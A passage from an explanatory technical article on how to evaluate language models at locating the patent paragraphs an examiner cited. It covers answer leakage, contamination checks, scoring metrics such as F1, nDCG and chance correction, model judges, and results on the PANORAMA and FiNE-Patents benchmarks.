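Ovcharov found no such leak in another law exam, where the options were pointers such as "i and iii" to statements in the question. Paragraphs are more like the options that did leak, because each can be read on its own.

A preference for one position can look like a leak. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on Ovcharov's filtered questions without seeing them, apparently better than chance. But it chose option A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions. To correct for this, he multiplied how often a model chose each position by how often the correct answer was there, and added up the results:

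expected score from habit = (A chosen × A correct) + (B chosen × B correct) + (C chosen × C correct) + (D chosen × D correct)

This gives 28.7% for Llama, which leaves only half a percentage point unexplained, and 25.0% for GPT-5.6, which leaves 26.5 points. A tester can avoid the calculation by asking each question several times with the gold passage in a different position each time. A model that ignores the content will then average exactly chance, or 20% for five options. Replacing the paragraph numbers with letters also helps in a patent test, because a model may use the numbers to favour paragraphs from the middle of the document.

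**Statement without the document.** *EpiQAL* (2026), a test of question answering in epidemiology, includes a run in which models answer without the document. Several strong models, including GPT-5-mini, fell to near zero on factual recall questions. Scores stayed higher in the other two parts of the test, where the answer options gave away some information. Ma and colleagues used a similar run to filter CiteVQA's questions. Given Ovcharov's result, testers should repeat that run with each new model, since a stronger model may be able to answer, without the document, questions that the filtering model could not.

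In passage identification, the model would have to name a paragraph in a patent it can't see. The tester should compare the model's score with that of a fixed rule, such as always naming a paragraph just past the middle. A clearly better score would suggest that the model had memorised the examination record.

Knappich and colleagues matched claims with passages using ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, and scored the results by F1, which combines precision and recall. When they pooled the passages for a whole claim, word overlap scored 13.6, random choice 7.9, and the best language model, Qwen3.5-397B, 27.4. When each passage had to match the right feature, word overlap scored 5.7, random choice 2.2, and the best model 20.9. Word overlap alone therefore scored about half as high as the best model for whole claims, but only about a quarter as high for individual features.

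Lim and colleagues report only a random baseline for PANORAMA's paragraph task. Their same-vocabulary distractors should make word matching less effective, but it would be easy to measure by how much.

### Checking for training-data contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains the test material. Examination records are public, so a model may have been trained on the same documents that the gold passages come from. Knappich and colleagues looked for their data in the largest searchable training corpus, the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train the open model OLMo 2. They searched for "The subject-matter of claim", a phrase found in most European search opinions. It appeared in 58 documents, mostly patent appeal decisions, and none was a search opinion. They also searched for the opening words of 100 claims from the dataset and found none of the claims.

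This is good evidence about OLMo 2's corpus but only indirect evidence about the models they tested, all Qwen models with unpublished training data. For such models, Knappich and colleagues recommend further checks, such as splitting the data by date to compare a model's scores on records published before and after its training data ends. This comparison works only if the two groups are otherwise similar. FiNE-Patents covers applications filed up to November 2025, so newer models may have seen all of its records. Lim and colleagues do not appear to have searched for PANORAMA's records in any training corpus.

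Ovcharov tested for memorization with a method that doesn't need access to the training data. He hid one wrong option and asked the model to reproduce it word for word. An examiner made up the wrong options, so a model can't work them out from the law. On suitable questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the hidden option almost exactly in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests that both had seen some of the exam. But they were no better at answering those questions from the options alone, so memory did not seem to explain their scores. In a patent test, the equivalent would be to give the model the application number and the start of the examiner's rejection, and ask it to continue the text.

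## How answers are scored

The same answers can get different scores under different scoring rules. In FiNE-Patents, one model's answers scored 27.4 under a strict rule and 55.1 under a lenient one. Random answers also score very differently under the two rules, so a score means little without its chance level, the score random answers would get.

### One correct option

When exactly one option is gold, the simplest score is exact match, the percentage of questions on which the model picks the gold option. Lim and colleagues report it for PANORAMA, but in their main score a gold answer earns 2 points, a silver answer 1 and any other answer 0:

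score = 100 × points earned / (2 × number of questions)

Suppose a model answers ten questions and picks the gold paragraph five times, the silver one twice and a wrong one three times. It earns 12 of 20 points, or 60%, although its exact match is 50%. A model with six gold answers and no silver ones would also score 60%, so a tester should publish both the points score and the exact match.

Answers in the wrong format also earn 0. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.00 across all 3,402 questions when the researchers asked it to reason before answering. Random choices would have earned some points, so the model was almost certainly failing to return a valid paragraph number, and its score doesn't show whether it can find the supporting paragraph.

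Lim and colleagues averaged 20 rounds of random answers and got 19.83% for exact match, close to the expected 20%, and 27.10% for the main score. The main score is 7.27 points higher because it gives half credit for silver answers, so random answers must have hit a silver paragraph about 14.5% of the time. If every question had a silver option, they would have hit one 20% of the time, so about 73% of the questions have one (14.5 / 20).

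Chance correction puts tests with different chance levels on one scale:

corrected score = (score − chance level) / (100 − chance level)

*MuseBench* (2026), a test on the audiovisual arts, uses this correction because its questions have different numbers of options. A perfect model gets 1, random answers average 0, and a negative result is worse than guessing. GPT-4o scored 63.33 on PANORAMA's main score and 56.06% on exact match:

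- main score: (63.33 − 27.10) / (100 − 27.10) = 0.50
- exact match: (56.06 − 19.83) / (100 − 19.83) = 0.45

GPT-4o was therefore about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The 56.06% is the exact-match score, although Lim and colleagues describe it as an "accuracy gain over chance". The gain over chance is about 36 percentage points.

When GPT-4o missed the gold paragraph, it chose silver paragraphs, which the examiner had cited for something else, more often than chance would predict. Silver paragraphs made up 33% of its errors, compared with 18% for random answers. Its overall rate of choosing silver paragraphs was 14.5%, the same as for random answers, because it made far fewer errors.

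Some test questions have answers with several parts. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, calculates the chance of guessing the whole answer to each question by multiplying the chances of guessing each part. If a patent test asked for a yes-or-no verdict and one of five paragraphs, the chance of guessing both would be 1/2 × 1/5, or 10%.

A tester can check a correction for chance by scoring a simple program that should do no better than chance. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test on industrial machines, did this and got corrected scores of +4.3%, −0.2% and +6.2% on three levels of difficulty. The last score revealed a question template that accepted too wide a range of answers. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for judging benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only to benchmarks that state the score expected from random guessing for every task.

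### Sets of passages

Suppose an examiner cited paragraphs 10, 11, 12 and 40 of a 100-paragraph patent, and a model returns paragraphs 11, 12, 13, 40 and 55, in that order. The examiner cited three of those five.

- precision = gold passages returned / all passages returned = 3/5 = 0.60
- recall = gold passages returned / all gold passages = 3/4 = 0.75
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.67

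F1 penalizes returning too many or too few paragraphs. A model that returned all 100 paragraphs would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.04, for an F1 of 0.08. Returning only paragraph 40 would give perfect precision but a recall of 0.25, for an F1 of 0.40. F1 weights precision and recall equally whatever the user needs, so a lawyer who needs a single good passage might find the second answer more useful than its score suggests.

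Every wrong passage lowers precision by the same amount. For example, paragraph 13 lowers it as much as paragraph 55 does, even though paragraph 13 directly follows a gold passage and may continue its description, while paragraph 55 may be about something else entirely.

They also ignore the order of the answers. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) takes order into account by giving each gold passage a credit of 1 / log₂(rank + 1). The credit is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.50 for third and 0.43 for fourth. The total is then divided by the total for a perfect ranking:

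- the model's list, with gold passages in places 1, 2 and 4: 1 + 0.63 + 0.43 = 2.06
- a perfect list, with gold passages in places 1 to 4: 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43 = 2.56
- nDCG = 2.06 / 2.56 = 0.80

If the model had put its two wrong paragraphs first, nDCG would have fallen to 0.51, while F1 would have stayed at 0.67. However, nDCG does not penalise wrong paragraphs added to the end of the list. Adding 50 of them would leave nDCG at 0.80 but lower precision to 0.05.

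Testers can also combine scores from many patent claims in different ways. They can calculate F1 for each claim and take the average, or calculate it from average precision and average recall. Knappich and colleagues apparently used the first method, because they report a precision of 20.7, a recall of 56.8 and an F1 of 27.4 for their best model, while the harmonic mean of the first two figures is 30.3. The two methods can differ much more than this. If a model has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2 on one claim, and the reverse on another, its F1 is 0.33 on each, so the first method gives 0.33. Average precision and average recall are both 0.6, so the second method gives 0.6.

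Recall is undefined when there are no gold passages, because the formula would divide by zero. In FiNE-Patents, Knappich and colleagues avoid this by calculating passage scores only for rejected patent claims, where the examiner found every feature of the claim in the earlier patent. The passage scores therefore don't measure whether a model would return nothing for a feature the document lacks.

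### Partial credit for similar text

Knappich and colleagues base their partial-credit scores, called soft scores, on ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure, which is 1 for identical texts:

- soft precision = the average, over returned passages, of each passage's highest ROUGE-L score against any gold passage
- soft recall = the average, over gold passages, of each passage's highest ROUGE-L score against any returned passage

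To continue the example, assume these overlaps:

| Paragraph | Status | Closest match | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 12 and 40 | Gold and returned | Itself | 1.00 each |
| 13 | Returned but not gold | Gold paragraph 12 | 0.50 |
| 55 | Returned but not gold | Gold paragraph 40 | 0.20 |
| 10 | Gold but not returned | Returned paragraph 11 | 0.40 |

Soft precision is (3 + 0.50 + 0.20) / 5 = 0.74, and soft recall is (3 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.85. Soft F1 is 0.79, compared with a strict F1 of 0.67. Under soft scoring, paragraph 13 lowers the model's score less than paragraph 55 does.

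Soft scores help when an examiner has left a supporting passage uncited. Knappich and colleagues argue that word overlap is a reasonable measure here because a single patent tends to use the same terms throughout. But the same consistency gives irrelevant paragraphs some credit, since any two paragraphs of a patent share many words. Soft scores therefore need their own chance level. These are the F1 scores for whole patent claims:

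| Method | Strict F1 | Soft F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 7.9 | 34.4 |
| Word overlap with the feature | 13.6 | 46.9 |
| Similarity of meaning (Qwen3 embeddings) | 17.4 | 45.8 |
| Best language model (Qwen3.5-397B) | 27.4 | 55.1 |

The language model's soft score is twice its strict score, but its lead over random answers is about the same on both, at 20.7 and 19.5 points. Searching by meaning ranks second on the strict score but third on the soft one, slightly behind searching by word overlap, perhaps because the soft score itself measures word overlap. Testers should not rank search methods by a soft score alone.

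Soft scores can also reward a passage that contradicts the statement. For example, "The network is retrained every night" and "The network is never retrained at night" share most of their words.

Similar measures are useful when a model quotes its evidence instead of giving a paragraph number. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compares each quotation with the gold text using ROUGE-L and two other overlap measures. It scores the choice of document separately, so that a good score on one cannot hide a bad score on the other.

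### Ranked lists

A search system usually returns a ranked list and leaves the user to decide how far down to read. Hit rate at k is the share of statements for which at least one gold passage is among the first k results. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 / (rank of the first gold passage). If the first gold passages for three statements are in places 1, 3 and 10, then:

- hit rate at 3 = 2/3 = 0.67
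- hit rate at 10 = 3/3 = 1.00
- mean reciprocal rank = (1 + 0.33 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.48

Both scores suit a user who needs one good passage and will stop at the first, because they ignore everything after it. The list 11, 12, 13, 40, 55 gets full marks on both, although it omits paragraph 10 and includes two wrong paragraphs.

The same system can look mediocre or good depending on the score. When Rampisela and colleagues tested BM25, a keyword search method, on finding cited paragraphs in LegalPincite, its hit rate was 0.631 in the top three results and 0.769 in the top ten, and its mean reciprocal rank was 0.560. The scores in the earlier comparison of masked and original text are nDCG over the first ten results. Rampisela and colleagues recommend scoring only the top few results, because the dataset's incomplete labels would make recall unreliable.

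Random guessing has a negligible chance of finding a gold passage among all 593,877 paragraphs in the collection, but not within a single document. In a judgment of 49 paragraphs with one gold passage, ten random results include it 20% of the time. In the 100-paragraph patent with four gold passages, five random results include at least one 19% of the time. Hit rates from searching the whole collection therefore aren't comparable with those from searching a single document.

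### By feature or by whole patent claim

Pooling the passages for a whole patent claim hides errors where a model finds the right passages but assigns them to the wrong features. In the email patent, the correct paragraphs are 31 for the tokens, 44 for the network and 58 for the labels. A model that answered 44, 58 and 31 would have a perfect F1 for the whole patent claim and an F1 of 0 for every feature. A user who only wants to know which paragraphs to read could still use that answer, but an examiner who has to write the rejection could not. In FiNE-Patents, scores by feature also separated the models more clearly.

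The model divides the patent claim into features on its own, so scoring by feature requires matching its features to the examiner's. Knappich and colleagues match each of the model's features to the examiner's feature with the smallest edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. This works well when the model and the examiner divide the claim similarly.

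This matching can fail when the model divides the patent claim more finely than the examiner did. Suppose the model splits "applying a neural network to the tokens" into "applying a neural network" and "to the tokens". The second piece is 26 edits away from the feature it came from but only 14 from "turning text into tokens", mainly because that feature is shorter. If the model correctly gives paragraph 44 for this piece, the paragraph will count as a wrong answer for "turning text into tokens". A tester can estimate how often this happens by reading a sample of the matches, or remove the problem by giving the model the examiner's division.

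Features that the earlier patent lacks have no gold passages, so they need a different score. Knappich and colleagues treat the text that the applicant added to the claim before grant as a sign of what was new. They count how many characters of that text fall within the features that the model labeled novel, and calculate precision, recall and F1 from the overlap.

### Model judges of support

An answer key can't cover statements that a model writes itself, so someone has to read each cited passage and decide whether it supports the statement. With thousands of citations, testers usually give this work to another language model, called a judge. A judge can also credit correct passages that are missing from an answer key. A judge is unnecessary when the test has one correct option and the model returns a paragraph number.

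Cheaper software is available, but its accuracy varies greatly between datasets. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, compared eight automatic scorers with human labels. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a scorer rates a randomly chosen supported statement above an unsupported one, where 0.5 is chance. A model trained to recognise when one text implies another scored 0.90 on a dataset of short statements but 0.53 on a dataset of long answers. A measure of word similarity scored 0.69 on the short statements and 0.91 on the long answers. The accuracy of language-model judges did not drop this sharply on any dataset, but they cost about 100 times as much, could give different verdicts on different runs, and were not the best on every dataset.

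To check a judge, testers have people label a sample and measure how well the judge agrees with them, often as kappa. Recent results are often high. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 between GPT-4o mini and the majority of three annotators on five kinds of judgment about citations. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test on Chinese legal research reports, a judge and an expert reached a kappa of 0.82. But in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and the judge agreed on whether a citation supported a statement only 75% of the time, or 81% after excluding one system whose statements were hard to interpret.

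The direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number, because a lenient judge makes a tested model look better than it is and a harsh one makes it look worse. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, the judge was usually more lenient than the researchers. In 85% of their disagreements, it accepted a statement as fully supported and they did not. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) found the opposite with a different judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two annotators each labelled 70 pairs of medical statements and quotations, and in all 14 of their disagreements with the judge, the judge gave the lower grade.

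The same model can get very different results from different judges. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave identical outputs to five automatic judges. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, mostly because the strict judges rejected citations that were supported. Two such rates are comparable only if they come from the same judge with the same instructions.

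Goo and colleagues also found that judges agreed about which citations were supported but not about which to flag. Neither overall agreement nor kappa reveals this clearly. Suppose two judges each flag 10 of 100 citations but have only 3 flags in common. They agree on 86 citations (3 that both flag and 83 that both accept), which sounds good. Kappa is only 0.22, because chance agreement is 82%. The most informative figure is the agreement on flags:

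agreement on flags = 2 × flagged by both / (flagged by the first + flagged by the second) = 6/20 = 0.30

Goo and colleagues measured 0.27 to 0.30 among three of their judges. A tester who wants a list of bad citations to correct should look at this figure first.

How testers choose the sample affects kappa too. *Verifiable by Construction* used 30 pairs that the judge had called fully supported, 30 partially supported and 10 unsupported. Such a balanced sample shows how the judge handles difficult cases, but it lowers chance agreement, so the paper's kappas of 0.81 and 0.86 are not comparable with a kappa from ordinary output, in which most citations may be sound. Small samples also add uncertainty. If a judge agrees with people on 45 of 50 examples, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

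Partial support is the hardest grade to judge. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on 45 systems' answers to 36 topics and found that most disagreements involved partial support. Yeginbergen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and two of the authors grade support from 1 to 5, and the most common disagreements were between neighbouring grades. They then merged the grades into no support (1 or 2), partial support (3) and full support (4 or 5), which raises agreement but discards some detail.

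Some disagreements between human and model judges come from human error. In the TREC comparison, another human judge re-examined cases where GPT-4o and the first human disagreed, and sided with GPT-4o more often than with the first human. Some of the first judges' errors came from careless reading. A tester should therefore have a second person review disagreements before counting them as the model's errors.

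Other language models are a poor substitute for those people. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) scored eight judges against labels from six language models, so a high score means only that a judge agrees with other models. Ding and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other on 160 examples but only moderately with people.

The judge's instructions should also separate relevance from support. In an example from *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, a statement calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The textbook covers the right subject but contradicts the statement, so a judge asked only whether the source is relevant may reasonably accept the citation. The labelling models disagreed most often about whether such sources were relevant.

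### Choosing a score

The best score depends on the form of the task and on what the user will do with the answer.

| Form of the task | Main score | Figures to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among given passages | Exact match, corrected for chance | Silver answers and invalid answers, counted separately |
| Searching a whole document for a set of passages | Precision, recall and F1, by feature where the labels allow it | Score of random answers, number of passages returned, method of averaging |
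| Searching a whole document for a ranked list | Hit rate at the number of results a user will read, or nDCG if several passages matter | Hit rate of random results in documents of the same length |
| Checking a stated pinpoint | Share of sound citations accepted and share of bad ones rejected | Proportion of bad citations in the test |
| Answering and citing | Share of questions with both a correct answer and a supporting passage | Name and version of the judge, its agreement with people and the direction of its errors |

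## Choosing among five paragraphs

PANORAMA, by Lim and colleagues, includes a multiple-choice task called Paragraph Identification for Patent Claims (PI4PC). In each of its 3,402 test questions, the model receives a rejected patent claim, an earlier patent that the examiner cited against it, and five paragraphs from that earlier patent. Exactly one paragraph is labeled gold, and at most one is labeled silver. In results published in October 2025, the best model, GPT-4o, chose the gold paragraph 56% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

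### What the model reads

In their main text, Lim and colleagues describe the input as the five paragraphs and the title, abstract and claims of the patents. But the prompt in their appendix also includes the cited patent's full specification, the long numbered description that makes up most of a patent.

Judging by their length, the test prompts almost certainly included the whole patent. Based on average lengths in the dataset, a prompt without the specification would be roughly 3,000 tokens long. The test prompts averaged 12,937 tokens, about the length expected with a full specification of some 130 paragraphs. These counts must be for finished prompts, because the version that asks for written reasoning is 28 tokens longer, which matches its extra instructions.

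The model can use the rest of the document to interpret the five paragraphs, which it couldn't do with isolated excerpts. If paragraph 45 of the email patent mentions "the network", for example, the model can look back to paragraph 44 to identify which network. The model can also find a better paragraph outside the five, but it gets no credit for naming it. To prevent such answers, the researchers instruct the model to return exactly one number from the list.

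They also tell the model that the examiner rejected the claim and ask which paragraph "best supports the rejection". The model never has to decide whether the patent discloses the feature at all, and "none of these" is not an option.

The prompt template has room for only one of the applicant's claims, so the model sees a dependent claim (one that adds a feature to an earlier claim) without the earlier claim. For example, it might see "The method of claim 1, wherein the neural network has several layers" and have to infer what the method is from the application's title and abstract. This probably does little harm, since an examiner usually cites a paragraph against a dependent claim for the feature it adds.

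### How the researchers filled the options

Every question includes a gold paragraph, and many also include a silver one. Lim and colleagues filled the remaining three or four places with neighbours of the gold paragraph, paragraphs with similar terminology, and random paragraphs, none of which the examiner had cited. They don't report the proportion of each kind or how they measured similarity.

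Using neighbouring paragraphs as wrong options makes those options harder to rule out, but it can also reveal the answer. If the options are paragraphs 12, 44, 45, 58 and 90, someone who knows that the test often pairs the gold paragraph with its neighbour can narrow the choice to 44 and 45 without reading the claim, and will then be right half the time. The options in the researchers' sample question are 10, 20, 39, 48 and 65, so the pattern does not occur in every question. The questions are public, so a tester could count how often it occurs.

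One solution to this problem is to add a second pair of neighbouring paragraphs, neither of them gold. If the options were 44, 45, 89, 90 and 12, the model could no longer use adjacency to single out one pair. Replacing the numbers with letters would not solve the problem, because the model could still find the options in the specification and see which two are adjacent.

### Results

Lim and colleagues tested 12 models. They gave ten of them two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and one asking the model to write out its reasoning first. The two models built for reasoning got only the second prompt. The main score gives half credit for silver answers.

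| Model | Exact match, direct (%) | Exact match, with reasoning (%) | Score, direct | Score, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.06 | 55.73 | 63.33 | 62.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.61 | 54.67 | 61.96 | 61.72 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53.29 | 52.44 | 60.55 | 59.94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.59 | 54.09 | 57.33 | 60.55 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | – | 52.66 | – | 58.98 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 46.53 | 48.94 | 54.66 | 56.22 |
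| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 41.21 | 43.09 | 49.40 | 51.06 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.74 | 26.16 | 44.34 | 31.11 |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 35.98 | 34.16 | 44.55 | 41.34 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B (reasoning model) | – | 30.99 | – | 35.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.96 | 39.71 | 29.25 | 48.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.88 | 0.00 | 9.61 | 0.00 |
| Random answers | 19.83 | – | 27.10 | – |

GPT-4o scored about 36 percentage points above guessing. It led Gemini by less than half a point, or about 15 questions, which is too small a difference to rank the two. Qwen2.5-32B, whose weights anyone can download, scored less than three points behind GPT-4o and ahead of Claude when both answered directly.

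The 3,402 questions are not independent, so the margin of error is larger than the 1.7 points or so either way that independent questions would give. The researchers put 5% of the applications, at most about 400, in the test set, so each application supplies more than eight questions on average. A model that misinterprets an invention is likely to get several of its questions wrong.

The legal ground for the rejection made little difference. GPT-4o chose the gold paragraph for 56.7% of claims rejected for lack of novelty and 56.0% of those rejected as obvious. Claude's figures were 53.7% and 50.7%. The gap may be small because a paragraph cited for obviousness can still be the best of the five even if it discloses only one feature of the claim.

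Lim and colleagues also report a sharp drop for claims rejected on both grounds, and suggest that these are substantially more complex. Gemini scored highest on them, with 51.67, or 31 of 60 possible points. The test set contains only 30 such questions, so a difference of ten points could easily be due to chance.

All these figures apply only when the right patent has already been found. *Novel or Not?* (2026), which introduces a newer test of patent examination, points out that PANORAMA evaluates each stage separately. In PANORAMA's document task, GPT-4o picked exactly the right patents from eight candidates 49% of the time when it answered directly. If success at choosing the patents and success at choosing the paragraph were independent, it would get both right about 27% of the time.

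### Which wrong paragraphs the models chose

The published scores reveal how often a model chose a silver paragraph, because each silver answer adds half a point to the main score and nothing to exact match:

silver answers (%) = 2 × (main score − exact match)

This accounts for 14.5% of GPT-4o's answers and about a third of its errors, compared with 18% of errors for random answers. It accounts for 31% of errors for Qwen2.5-32B, 29% for Gemini and 24% for Claude.

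These shares understate how often silver paragraphs were chosen when available, because only about 73% of the questions have one. If GPT-4o did equally well on questions with and without a silver option, it chose the silver paragraph in about 20% of the questions that had one. If all its answers were also valid, it chose one of the three uncited paragraphs in another 24%, or 8% each on average. It would then have chosen a silver paragraph two and a half times as often as a given uncited one.

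There are two plausible explanations. The silver paragraph may disclose part of the claim, so the answer is defensible and half credit seems fair. Or the model may tend to pick paragraphs that look like ones an examiner would cite, such as a concrete description of how a component works. The model then gets half credit for recognising a type of paragraph without matching it to the claim. Reading 50 of GPT-4o's silver answers alongside their claims would show which is more common, but Lim and colleagues do not report such an analysis.

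Llama 3.1 8B's errors are different. When answering directly, it was right on only 7.88% of questions, while choosing at random from the list would have been right about 20% of the time. If its valid answers were no worse than guesses, at most about 40% of its answers were valid. This supports the view that its zero with written reasoning was also a formatting failure. The researchers do not explain the zero or report how many answers were invalid, so their results do not confirm this directly.

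The prompt may have contributed, because its shared instructions tell the model not to provide "reasoning, or explanations", but the version with written reasoning then asks for a reason before the answer. The larger models evidently handled this contradiction. Anyone who reuses the prompt should remove the contradiction and count invalid answers separately.

### Writing out the reasoning first

Asking for written reasoning lowered exact match for six of the ten models and raised it for four. Most changes were under three points. The large ones were among small models, with Qwen2.5-7B gaining 16 points and Gemma-3-12B losing 11. Some of these differences may reflect changes in how often the models produced valid answers.

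The two reasoning models did no better than ordinary models of the same size from the same developers. QwQ-32B scored about the same as Qwen2.5-32B, and EXAONE-Deep-32B scored 12 points lower than EXAONE-3.5-32B.

Lim and colleagues also tried guiding the reasoning step by step. They told the model to split the claim into numbered limitations, identify the key features, and rate how well each of the five paragraphs matched each limitation. This resembles what an examiner does, and the researchers refined the instructions over about ten rounds. Yet the scores fell:

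| Model | Free reasoning | Guided reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.62 | 59.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.72 | 60.91 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.55 | 56.57 |

The researchers suspect that their instructions were too simple, since no examiner wrote them. Some of the instructions also seem to mislead the model by having it judge whether a paragraph presents "innovative improvements" to existing technology, which doesn't affect whether the paragraph discloses a feature of the claim. For example, a background paragraph that describes a standard neural network is enough to disclose a neural network.

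The answer key may also explain some of the models' errors. The examiner may have cited several paragraphs for different features, but the key counts only one of them as correct. A careful comparison favours the paragraph that covers the most features. A model could therefore reason correctly about the texts and still have no way to tell which paragraph is marked correct.

These results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and most of them had little or no special training in reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence about how reasoning affects the models in use in December 2026.

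### What fine-tuning taught the small models

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. Lim and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on PANORAMA's 64,210 training questions, going through the set twice. They trained the models to answer directly because the dataset contains no model reasoning to imitate. All three then scored higher than GPT-4o's 63.33, which it achieved without such training:

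| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.61 | 69.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.25 | 68.87 |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 44.55 | 65.84 |

The researchers published no exact-match results for the fine-tuned models. If Llama chose silver paragraphs as often as GPT-4o did, its exact-match score would be about 63%.

Part of the improvement surely comes from learning to return a valid number, especially for Llama, which had been below chance. EXAONE gives a cleaner comparison because it was already well above chance before training and still gained 21 points. Better formatting also can't explain how all three models overtook GPT-4o, so the training must have taught them something about which paragraph to choose.

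The models may have become better at comparing a claim with a technical description. The training and test questions came from different patent applications, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Patent language is unusual, and 64,000 examples may well help a small model recognise that "a fastening means" in a claim can be a screw in the description.

The other possibility is that the models learned the habits of examiners and of the people who built the test, which they could use to choose a paragraph without reading the claim. Examiners may prefer paragraphs that describe a whole embodiment or refer to a drawing. The models could also have learned that the gold paragraph often has a neighbour among the options.

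Much of the lead over GPT-4o probably comes from learning which of several defensible paragraphs an examiner tends to cite. Training consisted of about 1,000 updates, each based on 128 questions, and supplied only the correct paragraph numbers, without explanations. That seems unlikely to have made a model with eight billion parameters better than GPT-4o at understanding technical text.

A tester could use the silver paragraphs to check this. Suppose the examiner cited paragraph 44 against claim 3 and paragraph 58 against claim 5, and the tester asks about both claims with the same five options. A model that only recognises the kind of paragraph examiners cite will give the same answer twice and be right at most once, while a model that compares the texts can be right both times. The tester would have to leave out pairs of claims against which the examiner cited the same paragraph.

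A patent office that wants draft citations in the style of its own examiners has less reason to care which explanation is right, because it wants the model to reproduce their habits too. But a model used on contracts or scientific papers must be able to compare texts, and a high PI4PC score after fine-tuning is poor evidence that it can.

### An earlier test with European search reports

Chikkamath, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT vs. Google Gemini*, ran a smaller test of the same kind using 49 European patent applications on text processing published in 2023. Each application's search report cited an earlier patent that the examiner considered enough by itself to defeat novelty or inventive step. The researchers gave the chatbots the applicant's main claim and nine paragraphs from the earlier patent, three cited and six uncited, and asked for the three most similar paragraphs that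 could challenge the claim's novelty.

They used the free web versions of both chatbots, which returned errors when the text was much longer than about 1,500 words. They therefore could not include the full patent or a longer list of paragraphs. Preparing each case by hand took 35 to 40 minutes.

For comparison, three embedding models also ranked the paragraphs. These models turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar the texts are. Random answers would be right a third of the time.

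| Model | First choice cited by the examiner | All three choices, share cited |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 55.1% | 49.7% |
| Gemini | 49.0% | 46.9% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 53.1% | 42.2% |
| PatentSBERTa | 51.0% | 44.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 51.0% | 38.8% |
| Random answers | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Chikkamath and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that the chatbots outperformed the embedding models. ChatGPT's first choice was right in 27 cases, the best embedding model's in 26, and Gemini's in 24. Over all three choices, ChatGPT found 73 of the 147 cited paragraphs and PatentSBERTa found 65, a difference that could be due to chance. It is much more certain that ChatGPT did better than guessing, which would have found about 49.

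The uncited paragraphs were hard to rule out because most came from just before or just after the cited ones. The embedding model PatentSBERTa gave cited paragraphs an average similarity to the claim of 51.9 and uncited ones 48.2, on a scale where identical texts score 100. The gap was also only about four points for the other two embedding models.

This design may also allow a shortcut. When the examiner cited a single range, the researchers took three paragraphs from within the range, three from before it and three from after it, so the correct answers were the middle three in the patent's order. The researchers shuffled the list, but if the paragraphs kept their numbers, a model could have put them back in order and picked the middle three. The modest scores suggest that none of the models did so.

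Three of the nine paragraphs are correct here, so guessing is right much more often than on PI4PC, and ChatGPT's 55.1% cannot be compared directly with GPT-4o's 56.06% there. After correction for chance, ChatGPT's first choices score 0.33 and GPT-4o's exact match scores 0.45. Even the corrected figures are only loosely comparable, because GPT-4o could read the whole patent and its questions covered many fields of technology.

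### Newer models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published PI4PC results for models newer than those in the 2025 paper. Researchers have since tested newer models on other patent examination tasks. Knappich and colleagues have models search a whole document, and *PatRe* (2026) has them write office actions and applicants' replies. GPT-4o's 56% is a 2024 model's score and gives little idea of what current models would score.

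Rerunning the full test would take about 44 million input tokens per model. A sample of 500 questions would take about 6.5 million and give a margin of error of at least four points. The sample should draw on as many applications as possible, because ten questions about one invention provide less information than ten about different ones.

A tester would also need to check any new result for contamination. DxD, the group that hosts the questions on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, last updated them on 30 May 2025. The answers are in the same public files, so the training data of a model trained after that date may include them. PANORAMA covers office actions up to the end of 2024, and a tester could build new questions from later office actions in the same way.

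## Searching a whole document

A user without a shortlist of passages must search the whole cited document for the supporting ones. Methods range from counting shared words to having a language model read the entire document once for every feature of a patent claim. Knappich and colleagues compared four of these methods on European patents in July 2026. Their best model found more than half of the passages the examiner had cited, but the examiner had not cited about four in five of the passages it returned.

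### Four search methods

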